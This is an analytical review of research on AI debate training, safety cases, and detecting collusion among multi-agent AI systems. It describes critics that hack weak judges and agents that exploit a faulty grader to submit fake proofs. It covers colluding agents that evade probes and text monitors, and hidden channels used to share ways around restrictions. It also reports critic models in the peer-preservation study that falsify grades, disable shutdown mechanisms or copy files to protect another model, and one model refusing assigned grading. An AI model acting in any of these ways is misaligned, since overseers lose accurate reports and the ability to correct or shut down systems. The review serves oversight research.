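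In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B as judge. In the longer of their two formats, the solver proposed an answer, the critic objected, the solver replied, and the critic responded once more. After about 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy fell sharply, mostly because it began rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and sometimes praised a solution at first, then attacked it in its final turn. A stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, declined in the same way but more slowly.

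Yet the solver's accuracy kept rising. With the weaker judge, it ended between the accuracy of a solver trained without a critic and that of one trained on true answers. The solver can still improve because training compares several solutions to the same problem, so only the difference between their rewards matters. Suppose the judge passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones at first, but only 20% and 5% once the critic has influenced it. The difference has shrunk from 60 points to 15, but right answers still earn more, so the solver learns to give them. A solver that hacks the judge removes the difference by raising the pass rate for wrong answers. Spurious objections are therefore less damaging in training than hidden errors, but they would ruin a system that relied on the judge's verdicts.

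Wells and colleagues blame their rules, which always reward the critic for a rejection, even of a correct answer, and let it speak last. They suggest penalising objections that the solver can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. But these two features can't be the whole explanation, because Kenton and colleagues' standard debate has both and its judge remained reliable. Their critics had a tight word limit, and their judge was better able to check the mathematics. When they weakened that judge, their critics began bluffing too.

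The evidence from Wells and colleagues is preliminary because it comes from one random seed and they spent more effort on the debate prompts than on those for the baseline without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the problems were nearly too easy for the model, which Wells and colleagues had limited to 768 tokens per turn. These limitations don't make the takeover less of a warning, since it appeared under rules that a developer might well try first.

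### Whether the critic needs to learn

If critics can learn to exploit judges, a developer might prefer one that doesn't learn at all. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested this without any training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored every pair. Instead of updating the solver, they selected the solutions that scored best, as training would eventually favour them. If J(a, c) is the judge's score for solution a after critique c, a solver facing the best possible critic would choose the solution with the highest value of

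min over c of J(a, c),

meaning the one that survives its most damaging critique. Gould and colleagues could vary the pressure on each side separately, for example by picking the best of ten solutions but using an ordinary critique.

The experiments covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. Choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made no significant difference on average. A rebuttal raised accuracy on programs and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs, where giving the solver more thinking tokens worked better than debate.

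A follow-up analysis in the comments on the post suggests why a stronger critic added so little. Averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, and picking the harshest critique helped little more than averaging, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Much of the benefit of extra critiques may come from reducing noise in the judge's score.

Kenton and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their preliminary runs, debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic, and they consider it essential to train the critic alongside the solver. The amount of optimization pressure may explain the difference. Choosing among a few dozen solutions works on each question separately and can only find tricks the model already uses occasionally, while long training can teach the model a new trick that it then uses on every question.

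A side experiment by Kenton and colleagues supports this explanation. When they trained the solver on a fifth of the problems, its ability to please the judge carried over to new problems better than the mathematical skill it learned from true answers. This may be because the solver can exploit the same weakness in the judge on every kind of problem, while each kind needs different mathematics. A fixed critic could therefore be good enough in Gould and colleagues' tests and still fail late in a long training run. Their main experiment also had only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit from a stronger critic.

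When the correct answers are known, a developer can train agents to debate without a judge. *MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) does this for peer debate, in which some agents answer a question and others read those answers and revise them. Each revising agent earns credit for being right, minus the average accuracy of the answers it read, so it gains most when it is right and those answers are wrong. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 39.9% to 41.9%. The agents have no judge to persuade, but the method can't be used on tasks whose answers can't be checked, which are the tasks people proposed judged debate for.

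### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it with false results. The argument has four main claims:

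1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in no more than a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues say current techniques can't support a strong version of this argument. Experiments since then mostly concern the first three claims.

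For the first claim, the levelling off that Kenton and colleagues observed is some evidence that training can settle. But it could have settled at only a local equilibrium, and Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain winning strategies so that training won't reinforce them. Ruling this out requires evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. The test with misleading instructions doesn't provide that evidence, because those models readily tried the better strategy.

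The sketch is also about a different game, prover-estimator debate. Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents to play it in *When Debate Fails* and found that the agents settled into uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. They interpret this as a basic mismatch between the strategies the theory rewards and those training can find. Their debaters had only about a billion parameters and trained for at most 100 rounds, so limited ability is still a plausible explanation.

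The second claim looks weakest. It requires a judge without large systematic errors, and a preference for long or emphatic critiques is one such error. If a critic wins by exaggerating, more training will make it better at exaggerating, so reaching equilibrium is not reassuring when the game rewards the wrong behavior. Even in the successful experiment, the solver at its peak got about a quarter of the problems wrong. Those were mathematics problems with definite answers, which the research questions in the safety case often lack.

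Kenton and colleagues' most useful result for the safety case concerns the third claim. Continued training optimises the agent against the judge for as long as the agent is in use. In their experiment, optimising against the judge made the solver worse without a critic, but accuracy held up with one. The test problems came from the same pool as the training problems, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen when the agent's work changes.

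The fourth claim depends on the setting. Buhl and colleagues propose running the agent in an offline data centre, resetting it after each job, and accepting a research paper only if it passes several debates in a row. If a judge passed 20% of flawed papers and its errors were independent, five debates would let through about 3 in 10,000 flawed papers. But if the judge consistently missed a particular flaw, repeating the debate would not help catch it.

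*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases because they tend to justify a finished system at deployment, while safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. By that standard, a developer would treat the judge's preference for long critiques as a hazard when first designing the debate, and would keep looking for other hazards after deploying the agent.

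## Detecting collusion between agents

A safety case based on debate assumes that the two debaters keep opposing each other. Using votes or critics similarly assumes that the agents have not agreed on the result in advance, which a verdict alone can't confirm.

Suppose the online shop's payment change is faulty and five reviewers vote on it. If each is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the faulty change passes about 16% of the time. If two of them have agreed to approve everything, it passes whenever at least one of the other three makes a mistake, which is about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). The most common winning vote is then 3–2, which looks like honest disagreement over a hard case. The colluders may also have the best records on the panel, because if 80% of all changes are sound, approving everything makes them right 80% of the time.

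A colluding critic does more damage when it is the only critic, because no others can outvote it. Agreement between two critics is poor evidence for or against collusion, since correlated errors can also produce it. To recognise collusion, an overseer needs to know how the agents came to agree. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, count a group as colluding if its members have communicated, directly or through others, and all take the harmful action. Ideally, they would also require that the agents would have acted differently without the communication. Testing that means rerunning the episode with messages removed, which an overseer can't always do.

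### Whether opposed rewards prevent collusion

Judged debate is meant to make such arrangements unprofitable. In Kenton and colleagues' training debates, the two rewards add up to 1, so any deal that raises one debater's reward lowers the other's by the same amount. Suppose the critic can expose an error and hold the solver's reward to 0.25. If the critic stayed silent, the solver's reward would rise to 1 and the critic's would fall from 0.75 to 0. Even if the solver could share its reward, it would have to hand over its entire gain to make up for the critic's loss.

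This argument works only if each debater pursues nothing but its own reward. If both also want the faulty change to go live, and the critic values that outcome at more than 0.75, the critic does better by staying silent.

The argument is also weaker when one model plays both roles, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. If the model treats the roles as separate players, the rewards still oppose each other. But if it adds the two rewards, the total is 1 whatever the judge decides, so even a slight preference for the faulty change could determine how it acts in both roles. The critic in that experiment rarely conceded by the end of training, which shows that opposed rewards can make one model argue against itself. However, the model had no known aim that both roles could have served by cooperating.

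Repeated play often helps rivals cooperate, because they can trade favours over time. But two debaters who split a reward of 1 per debate gain nothing on average by taking turns to win, since their rewards over 100 debates still add up to 100. They can gain by colluding if the effort of arguing reduces their reward. If that effort takes 0.1 from each of two evenly matched debaters, they average 0.4 per debate when they argue and 0.5 when they stay silent and win alternately. They would need some memory of earlier debates to punish a partner that broke the deal.

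After training, agents usually receive no rewards, so the overseer has to rely on the habits they learned in training. The debaters that Kenton and colleagues instructed to mislead were still earning rewards, so they don't show how agents behave without them. Buhl and colleagues' safety case calls for training to continue during use, which would keep the rewards in place. It is an open question whether agents trained to oppose each other would keep doing so without rewards.

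### Peer k-oversight

Another approach is to divide control so that a coalition can't cause harm if an agent outside it acts correctly. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) defines an agent as responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the way to it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. A decision procedure ensures k-oversight if, for each harmful outcome it can produce, at least k agents are responsible.

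The paper's main example has six factories and three lakes. The factories, F1 to F6, release one load of waste each, in that order. F1 and F4 can use lake A or B, F2 and F5 can use B or C, and F3 and F6 can use C or A. The fish in a lake die if it receives four loads. Three AI agents choose the lakes, one for F1 and F4, one for F2 and F5, and one for F3 and F6.

After the first three releases, either every lake has one load or one lake has two. The last three factories can add at most two loads to any lake, so only a lake that already has two is in danger. Two of those factories can reach it, and they are controlled by different agents, either of which can save the fish by sending its load elsewhere. If the fish die, both agents are responsible, so the arrangement ensures two-oversight.

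Two agents would be enough, one controlling F1 to F3 and the other F4 to F6. Each could have put one load in every lake, and then no lake could have received more than three. Mohsen and Naumov prove more generally that whenever some division of control ensures k-oversight, a division among just k agents does too. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists.

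A procedure with (k + 1)-oversight protects against k colluders, because at least one responsible agent is outside the coalition and could have prevented the harm alone. Majority voting doesn't meet this standard. Suppose three of the shop's reviewers vote in turn on a faulty change, and two approvals are enough to pass it. If the first two approve, no reviewer could have stopped the change alone, so none is responsible. If the shop requires all three to approve, each could have stopped it, which gives three-oversight and protects against two colluders.

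Any one reviewer can now also block sound changes. If the shop counts that as harm too, the protection disappears, because the other reviewers can't overrule a veto. The definition also covers only what an agent could do, so an honest reviewer with a veto can still miss the dropped-connection fault. Copies of one model might all miss it, or all join the coalition.

### Regret and messages in Colosseum

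COLOSSEUM, an auditing framework by Nakamura and colleagues, gives agents tasks with an explicit scoring rule, so an auditor can calculate how much better the group could have done. In one task, modelled on the Jira system for tracking software work, agents discuss a list of jobs and then claim one each. The group's score rises with the number and priority of jobs claimed, and falls if an agent lacks the skills for its job or two agents claim the same one.

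Suppose three agents can earn the group these points, with a penalty of 5 for a duplicate claim.

| Agent | Payment fix | Tests | Documentation | Log clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The best joint outcome is for A to fix the payments, B to write the documentation and C to write the tests, for a total of 7 + 6 + 6 = 19. Instead, A takes the tests and B takes the documentation, the jobs that earn each of them the most, and they talk C into the payment fix. The total is 8 + 6 + 1 = 15, so the group's regret is 4.

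Group regret doesn't show who benefited, so Nakamura and colleagues also calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs. A and B could not have done better, so their regret is 0. C could have earned 4 points from the log clean-up, 3 more than it did, so its regret is 3. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it, which is 3 here.

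Since C might have chosen badly even without collusion, the language model GPT-5.4 reads the messages and rates the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. On 36 transcripts that three people also rated, it agreed with the human consensus about as well as an individual person did, but the sample is too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models by giving two randomly chosen agents a private channel. The researchers either left the pair's instructions unchanged or told the two agents to maximise their joint reward. The table compares both conditions with runs that had only a public channel.

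| | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The researchers call the effect of the private channel alone "unprompted collusion", but the evidence for it is weak. The advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, little more than the roughly half expected from random variation. The average rise was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. The collusion rating rose more reliably, by 0.51 (0.35 to 0.71), so the channel's effect on what agents wrote is clearer than its effect on what they did.

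Even the messages are ambiguous. In one example, two agents privately agree to do different jobs to avoid duplicating work, as a good team would. The experiment also can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of more chances to talk. In a follow-up with 50 random seeds, GPT-4.1-mini did gain a significant advantage (2.18, interval 0.07 to 4.30). Nakamura and colleagues had picked that model because its advantage was high in the first test, so they treat the result as exploratory.

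Agents instructed to collude often did so openly, but sometimes they planned to collude and then chose actions that did not help them. Across models, the measures of collusion based on messages and on actions were not significantly correlated. An auditor who read only the messages would therefore count failed plans as successes, while one who looked only at the actions could mistake bad luck or poor choices for a plan.

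Group regret can also miss collusion completely. In a hospital scheduling task, some coalitions had instructions to benefit themselves without lowering the overall result. When such a coalition included the agent in charge of shared supplies, group regret was about the same as in honest runs, but the coalition usually gained an advantage. An overseer with limited time should therefore focus on the agents that control shared resources.

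Nakamura and colleagues also tried a monitor that read the private channel and reported any coalition to all the agents. It cut the advantage of instructed coalitions from 3.8 to 0.4. A real overseer might not have access to such a channel. Calculating coalition advantage also requires knowing which agents are in the coalition and having a scoring rule for the work. The shop has no formula for the value of a payment change.

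### Looking inside the models

If colluding agents keep their plans out of the messages an overseer can see, evidence may still remain in their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise some property from these numbers. Using one requires access to the activations, which companies that sell a model only through an online service don't normally give customers.

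Rose and colleagues built the benchmark NARCBench to test probes on groups of agents. In its 50 main scenarios, four agents discuss a case and vote on it. Each scenario runs once with only honest agents and once with two colluders, which have a private channel for planning and private instructions to push through a particular outcome. The probe learns to separate colluders from honest agents and gives each agent a score.

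A further rule combines the agents' scores into one score for the group. Suppose four agents score 2.1, 1.8, 0.1 and −0.2. "Peak suspicion" takes the highest score, 2.1. "Deception split" subtracts the average of the lowest two from the average of the highest two, which gives 1.95 − (−0.05) = 2.0. Peak suspicion suits cases where one agent stands out. Deception split is suited to colluding pairs, but it requires the overseer to know how many agents are colluding. No rule worked best on every task.

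After training the probes on the committee scenarios, Rose and colleagues tested them on a card game in which one player passes hidden information to a partner in ordinary conversation. On each of four models, the best method had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and a few examples, caught only 11 of the 20 colluding runs. The probes' scores would be somewhat lower for an overseer who had to choose one method beforehand. The probes transferred only partly to settings where collusion arose without instructions. In one of those settings, agents mentioned their coordination in 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a monitor that reads messages would have found little evidence of it.

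Training a probe requires labelled examples, which exist only for schemes that someone has anticipated. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) proposes J-PACT, a method that doesn't need labels. It relies on the Jacobian lens, a technique that estimates from a model's activations which words the model is disposed to say. The J-space consists of the internal states that a few of these words can describe. J-PACT looks for concepts that two agents share with each other but not with the rest of the group.

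In its simplest form, let g(i, j) be 1 if agents i and j both hold a concept and 0 otherwise. In a group of N agents, the pair's score for that concept is

g(i, j) − Σ [g(i, k) + g(j, k)] / (2(N − 2)),

where the sum covers every agent k outside the pair and negative results count as zero. With four agents, a concept such as "mislead" scores 1 if only the pair holds it, 0.5 if one other agent does too, and 0 if all four do. The full method measures how strongly each agent holds a concept, averages over concepts and turns, and reports the most suspicious pair.

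Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluding agents held concepts related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse. When the same agents had honest instructions, 33 did. Molinari and Bettineschi then compared J-PACT with NARCBench's probes on the same four models. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Setting | Trained probe | J-PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Committee decisions | 0.993 | 0.921 |
| Card game with hidden signals | 0.999 | 0.991 |
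| Six other kinds of task, including code review | 0.729 | 0.519 |

The last row is the most informative about unfamiliar work. The probe was much less accurate there than on committees, and J-PACT's accuracy was close to chance. J-PACT assumes that honest agents have the same role, but in these tasks a developer might work with three reviewers, who naturally share concepts that the developer lacks. The method also had only one observation of each agent. The shop's coding agent and reviewers have different roles too, so J-PACT would be a poor choice for them. In a group of four, it also can't identify which of two pairs is colluding, because its formula compares each pair with the other.

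### Three pitfalls in testing collusion monitors

Even the high scores may be misleading. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, reused NARCBench's committee scenarios and added a code review task, with groups of three to eight agents. Their main addition was a set of agents that were told to collude but refused. Most of the results below come from committees of Qwen3-14B agents.

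**Outcome leakage** occurs when a monitor examines an episode after the vote. By definition, every successful collusion contains votes for the colluders' option, while honest runs rarely do. A rule that flags any run with such a vote reached an AUROC of 0.990 without examining the agents, but it cannot work before the vote. For two language models that read the conversations, AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to decide before the vote.

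Mohsin and Rahman propose scoring monitors before the vote and including failed attempts, which made up 59% of the total. Their criticism applies directly to NARCBench's near-perfect committee scores, because the benchmark scored those runs after the vote. It applies less to the card game, which has no vote.

**Instruction presence** is a more serious problem. In NARCBench, every colluder has instructions to collude and no honest agent does, so a probe can score well by detecting the instructions rather than the collusion. When Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe by NARCBench's method, it could not distinguish colluders from agents that had refused to collude (AUROC 0.46). Their rebuilt version of AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents with abnormal activations, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

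Including refusers among the honest examples in training raised the AUROC for telling the two groups apart to 1.00. But the refusers' instructions also contained a note that they had declined. When the researchers removed the instructions, the note and the private messages from the text that the model processed, the AUROC fell to 0.61. It fell less on code review (0.75) and with two other models (0.77 and 0.80). Part of the drop may have occurred because removing text gives the probe input unlike anything in its training. In a separate test that avoids this problem, the probe still raised an alarm in 59% of cases where colluders never acted on their instructions.

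This pitfall weakens nearly all of the activation results, including the card game, where the colluders also had special instructions. It probably affects the J-space study too, although Mohsin and Rahman did not test J-PACT. An agent told to mislead may hold the concept "mislead" whether or not it intends to obey, and two agents with the same instructions will share it. In the card game, Molinari and Bettineschi's simple baseline, which measures how strongly agents hold a list of collusion-related words, did as well as the trained probe, as one would expect if the instructions were what revealed the colluders. COLOSSEUM's test of a private channel alone avoids the problem because the agents had the same instructions with and without the channel.

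**The public-record ceiling** is the limit on what monitors can detect from agents' public messages, and it matters when comparing these monitors with probes. In 57% of committee attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the group's chosen option before the vote. To see how much the public record could reveal, Mohsin and Rahman trained a classifier on each agent's position in each round. The table shows how many attempts each monitor caught before the vote, with a threshold that flags 1% of runs without collusion.

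| Monitor | Attempts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained by NARCBench's method | 6% | 0.78 |
| Probe trained with refusers as honest examples | 86% | 0.99 |
| Classifier using agents' public positions | 5% | 0.68 |
| Classifier using the words in messages | 20% | 0.68 |
| Mistral-Small-24B reading the conversation | 25% | 0.67 |

Mohsin and Rahman conclude that text monitors do badly mainly because the public record contains little evidence, and that the better probe leads largely because it has access to the instructions. This weakens any claim that probes are better at interpreting the same behaviour, including the comparison with Claude Sonnet in the card game. However, two text monitors caught four or five times as many attempts as the classifier meant to represent the best possible reader. That classifier's "ceiling" is therefore not a true upper limit, and messages must contain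 useful clues besides the positions that agents state. AUROC alone is also not enough to judge a monitor, since the one in the first row scored a respectable 0.78 but missed 94% of attempts at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

### Detecting a decision or a hidden goal

Mohsin and Rahman tested whether activations reveal an agent's decision by giving agents identical instructions and letting each choose whether to collude. A probe trained on these choices separated those who joined from those who refused with an AUROC of 0.98 on new scenarios. It also distinguished the original colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.93 when the instructions were present and 0.73 without them, so the activations contain some trace of the decision itself. However, at a 1% false alarm rate, the best version of this probe caught only 45% of attempts, and more training examples did not help. Its worst mistakes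 were flagging honest agents that had coordinated in private.

In a separate experiment without the instructions, Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal into some agents by fine-tuning them on colluders' replies, then gave every agent the same honest prompt. The probe trained with refusers separated these agents from others fine-tuned on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995, and 0.991 on messages written before any colluder had argued publicly for the group's option. This is the best evidence that a probe can detect more than an instruction, which matters because an agent with a hidden goal may have no suspicious text for an overseer to find. But the test covered only ten scenarios, and the probe may have detected the style of the colluders' replies instead of their goal.

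Turning these scores into a working alarm was harder. At the threshold set on the original committees, the same probe flagged every group with the trained-in goal, but also 21% of the groups fine-tuned on honest replies and 28% of those with no fine-tuning. The probe trained on agents' choices gave no false alarms but caught only 14% of the groups with the goal. The problem was milder when the researchers moved the probe trained with refusers between committees and code review. It still ranked runs well (0.97 to 0.99), but a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gave 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. These differences matter a great deal when collusion is rare. An overseer can correct the threshold with honest runs from the new task. This requires no examples of collusion, but the overseer must be confident that those runs are honest.

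Agents are harder to catch when they know about the monitor. Mohsin and Rahman's detection rate fell from 87% to 71% when they told agents that a monitor was examining their internal states, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. Resetting the threshold restored much of the lost detection. Mohsin and Rahman did not test agents trained to evade a probe. They did test their probe on published episodes in which agents colluded without being instructed to and discussed it openly. The probe did no better than chance (0.50), while a simple classifier based on the words in the messages reached 0.89.

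## Whether agents report or protect one another

Monitors miss a good deal of collusion, so an overseer may depend on another agent to notice and report it. At the online shop, that could be an honest reviewer who learns that two others have agreed to approve everything. The reviewer must also be willing to report them, and two experiments from 2026 differed on whether agents will do this. In one, agents objected to cheating although nobody had asked them to look for it. In the other, agents assigned to grade another model falsified the grades to protect it.

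### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, they had set out to study how a large group of agents collaborates. They asked 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 mathematical problems in a language that software can check. They told every agent to write genuine proofs and warned that the system would detect any attempt to bypass the check and give it no credit. Only an automatic grader enforced the rule, and a flaw in it let some worthless proofs through.

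The agents solved 37 problems honestly in about an hour. Then one agent found a flaw that let it get fake proofs accepted. The system copied every accepted proof into a shared library, where other agents could read the fakes and learn the trick. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, and the technology site tbreak, which reproduces the paper's own chart, give the same breakdown of the agents.

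| Group | Share | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite their instructions |
| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and objected |
| Unaware | 62% | Never noticed it |

Overall, 38% of agents knew about the flaw, and more of them objected (24% of all agents) than cheated (14%). That is encouraging, but the "whistleblower" label covers agents that only warned other agents as well as those that filed reports with the organisers, so the share that tried to tell a person may be well below 24%. Some converts also filed technical reports about the flaw, so filing a report doesn't prove that an agent is honest. None of the four groups covers agents that noticed the cheating and said nothing, although an overseer would most like to know how common that is.

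Competition seems to have led some agents to start submitting fake proofs. Kumari (2026) explains in *Can AI agents police each other?* that each problem closed permanently once the grader accepted a proof, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a problem and lose it to another agent's fake. The lack of any penalty also mattered. One agent saw the grader accept other agents' fakes and concluded that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff".

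According to tbreak, the agents shared the same weights and core instructions and differed only in the mathematical persona each received. One model therefore produced cheats, converts and whistleblowers in the same run. A developer who sees one copy report a cheat can't assume that another copy will. This variation is mildly good news for a panel built from one model, because copies don't always all join a coalition.

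### Why the reports changed nothing

The agents that objected could post on a public board, send direct messages, inspect the shared library and file complaints through a private line they believed reached the organisers. One whistleblower messaged three other agents, filed formal bug reports and stopped working until someone restored the contest's integrity. Another confirmed the flaw on its own machine without submitting a fake, posted a public warning, filed a report and quit. Others asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems.

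Nobody read the private line until the researchers did so after the run. Kumari points out that the agents themselves could not remove a fake proof, block another agent, reopen a problem or impose a penalty. Agents that quit in protest may even have helped the cheats by leaving them with fewer competitors.

A person watching the line would still have had to act within minutes. A report would be more useful if it triggered an automatic response, such as a pause on accepting new proofs until someone looked. But then, as with a veto on the shop's panel, one mistaken or malicious report would stop everybody's work.

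Paglieri and colleagues recommend something more ambitious, drawing on political economist Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage shared resources. They treat the library as such a resource and call for "graduated sanctioning and collective-choice rules", as quoted in The Indian Express. Graduated sanctions start small and grow with repeated offences, while collective-choice rules let members help set the rules they live by. They also advise developers to give agents communication channels that people can monitor and audit, because agents without any tend to improvise hidden ones.

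Recent incidents offer some support for that last point. Clark describes agents, apparently OpenAI's, that were only supposed to read the internet but left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, where they pooled answers and shared ways around their restrictions. According to tbreak, Paglieri and colleagues note that agents in such hidden channels showed little dissent, unlike those in their own experiment. But the incidents differed from the experiment in many other ways, so the openness of the channel may not explain the difference in dissent.

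None of these remedies was part of the experiment, and some could backfire. If agents had the power to punish one another, exploiters could use it on whistleblowers. Whistleblowers outnumbered exploiters here, but in a vote, most voters would have known nothing about the matter. Sanctions also do little about cheating that most members never notice. Paglieri and colleagues call the outcome "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". That seems too generous to the agents, since 14 in 100 broke an explicit rule.

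Several agents proposed a narrower fix, checking that each accepted proof established the original statement. This would probably have stopped the fake proofs. Paglieri and colleagues object that graders would need patching endlessly and that exploiters would move faster than the patches. They may be right over the long run, but a better grader can be used alongside a working complaints channel, and it also helps when no agent notices the cheating.

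### Critics that protect the model they grade

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested what a critic does when an honest verdict would get another model shut down. "Peer-preservation" means acting to protect another model without being asked. The study covered eight models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and three from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7).

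Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes a fictional AI company where a critic agent has to assess another model. In one version, the critic marks the other model's answers, which contain enough errors for it to fail. In another, the critic grades the other model on a year of financial results, and the losses justify only the lowest grade. In both versions, an honest assessment leads to the other model being shut down. Before deciding, the critic comes across a record of how well the two have worked together.

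Some critics raised failing scores just enough to keep the other model above the shutdown threshold. Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as right. In a scratchpad it had been told nobody would monitor, it reasoned that this would lift the score above the threshold. Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate reporting against protecting its partner. These notes are better evidence of intent than the inflated scores alone, which could also come from careless marking.

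All eight models protected other models, but not all of them did so by falsifying grades. The study also covered disabling shutdown mechanisms and copying a model's files to another server. Its headline rate of up to 99% is the highest for any of these behaviours, so it does not measure how often critics inflate scores. The highest figure Kahn reports, 99.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, is for disabling a shutdown mechanism.

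Two comparisons help to separate protection from ordinary reviewer error. The first varied the critic's relationship with the model it reviewed. Critics protected even models with a record of poor cooperation, but protected cooperative ones more. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a good record is also a reason to expect good work, and a critic might give a model it trusts the benefit of the doubt on a borderline answer. The second comparison varied whether critics believed people were watching. In some cases, they scored accurately when they thought they were being watched and inflated scores when they thought they were not. An inability to recognise wrong answers would not explain this difference, because it would cause errors in both conditions.

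Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to complete tasks that would end in another model's shutdown, calling them "unethical" and arguing that the model deserved an appeal. This is still a failure to do the job, but it is far less dangerous than a false pass, which looks like any other pass to an overseer. An overseer who gets a refusal knows that the evaluation hasn't happened and can give it to someone else.

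### Objections to the scenarios

Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports that critics think the results may reveal more about how the researchers built the experiment than about cooperation between models. Kahn cites a precedent in earlier Google DeepMind research on models that schemed to avoid shutdown. The scheming nearly vanished without prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve the goal, and such wording was rare in the prompts that businesses use.

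Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the peer-preservation research, replied that her team's prompts contained no such wording and never mentioned protecting anyone. But the scenario could still prompt role-playing, because it gives the critic a familiar plot with a trusted partner, a failing score and an imminent shutdown. The researchers list role-playing as one possible explanation, along with imitation of training data, an overextended idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve other models. Song says they don't know which is right. They ran one scenario in agent software that companies use, but it involved copying a model's files, so it doesn't show how critics grade in real products.

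Later tests on five of the models mostly found again that they protected more cooperative partners more. The size of the effect was less stable. Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points, so a published rate may not hold for long, even for a model with the same name.

In a variant of the same tests, critics assessed a human employee instead of an AI, and the employee would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, critics distorted their assessments about as much for the person as for the AI. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems and fits better with critics applying their concern about harm too broadly. The distinction matters little to an overseer, because a critic that softens a verdict out of concern for its subject is as unreliable as one that does so out of loyalty.

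### Rivals, partners and penalties

Different incentives may help explain the opposite results. In the swarm, every fake proof took a problem away from the honest agents, so exposing the cheats both upheld the rules and served their own interests. In the peer-preservation scenarios, an inflated score did the critic no harm, while an honest one meant that another model would be destroyed. The punishment was also milder in the swarm, where the whistleblowers wanted the cheats to lose credit. They might have been less willing to report them if the punishment had been shutdown.

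The relationships between the agents differed just as much. The swarm's agents were colleagues at an imaginary conference, but they were competing for the same problems. The critics had read a record of past cooperation with the model they were grading. If that record matters as much as it seems to, the shop could keep the reviewer from seeing its history with the coding agent, or what will happen to that agent if the payment change fails. Hiding the consequences won't always work, since a capable reviewer may guess them, but it is easy to do and removes one reason to be lenient.

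An experiment that swapped the conditions could separate the effects of rivalry, past cooperation and the severity of the punishment, which are currently confounded. Researchers could tell a swarm that the organisers will shut down any agent caught cheating, and see whether whistleblowers still come forward. They could also penalise critics for each failing answer they pass, and see whether they still protect a trusted partner.

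The studies also differ in how often they were repeated. The detailed timeline of the swarm comes from one run, although The Next Web and tbreak report that similar groups emerged in independent runs. The 100 agents in a run can't be counted as independent observations, because they read the same library and public warnings, and one vocal objector could have prompted others. Peer-preservation rates are more stable because they come from repeated, separate trials on eight models. But the trials reuse a handful of scripted scenarios, so they show how models respond to those scenarios rather than to reviewing in general.

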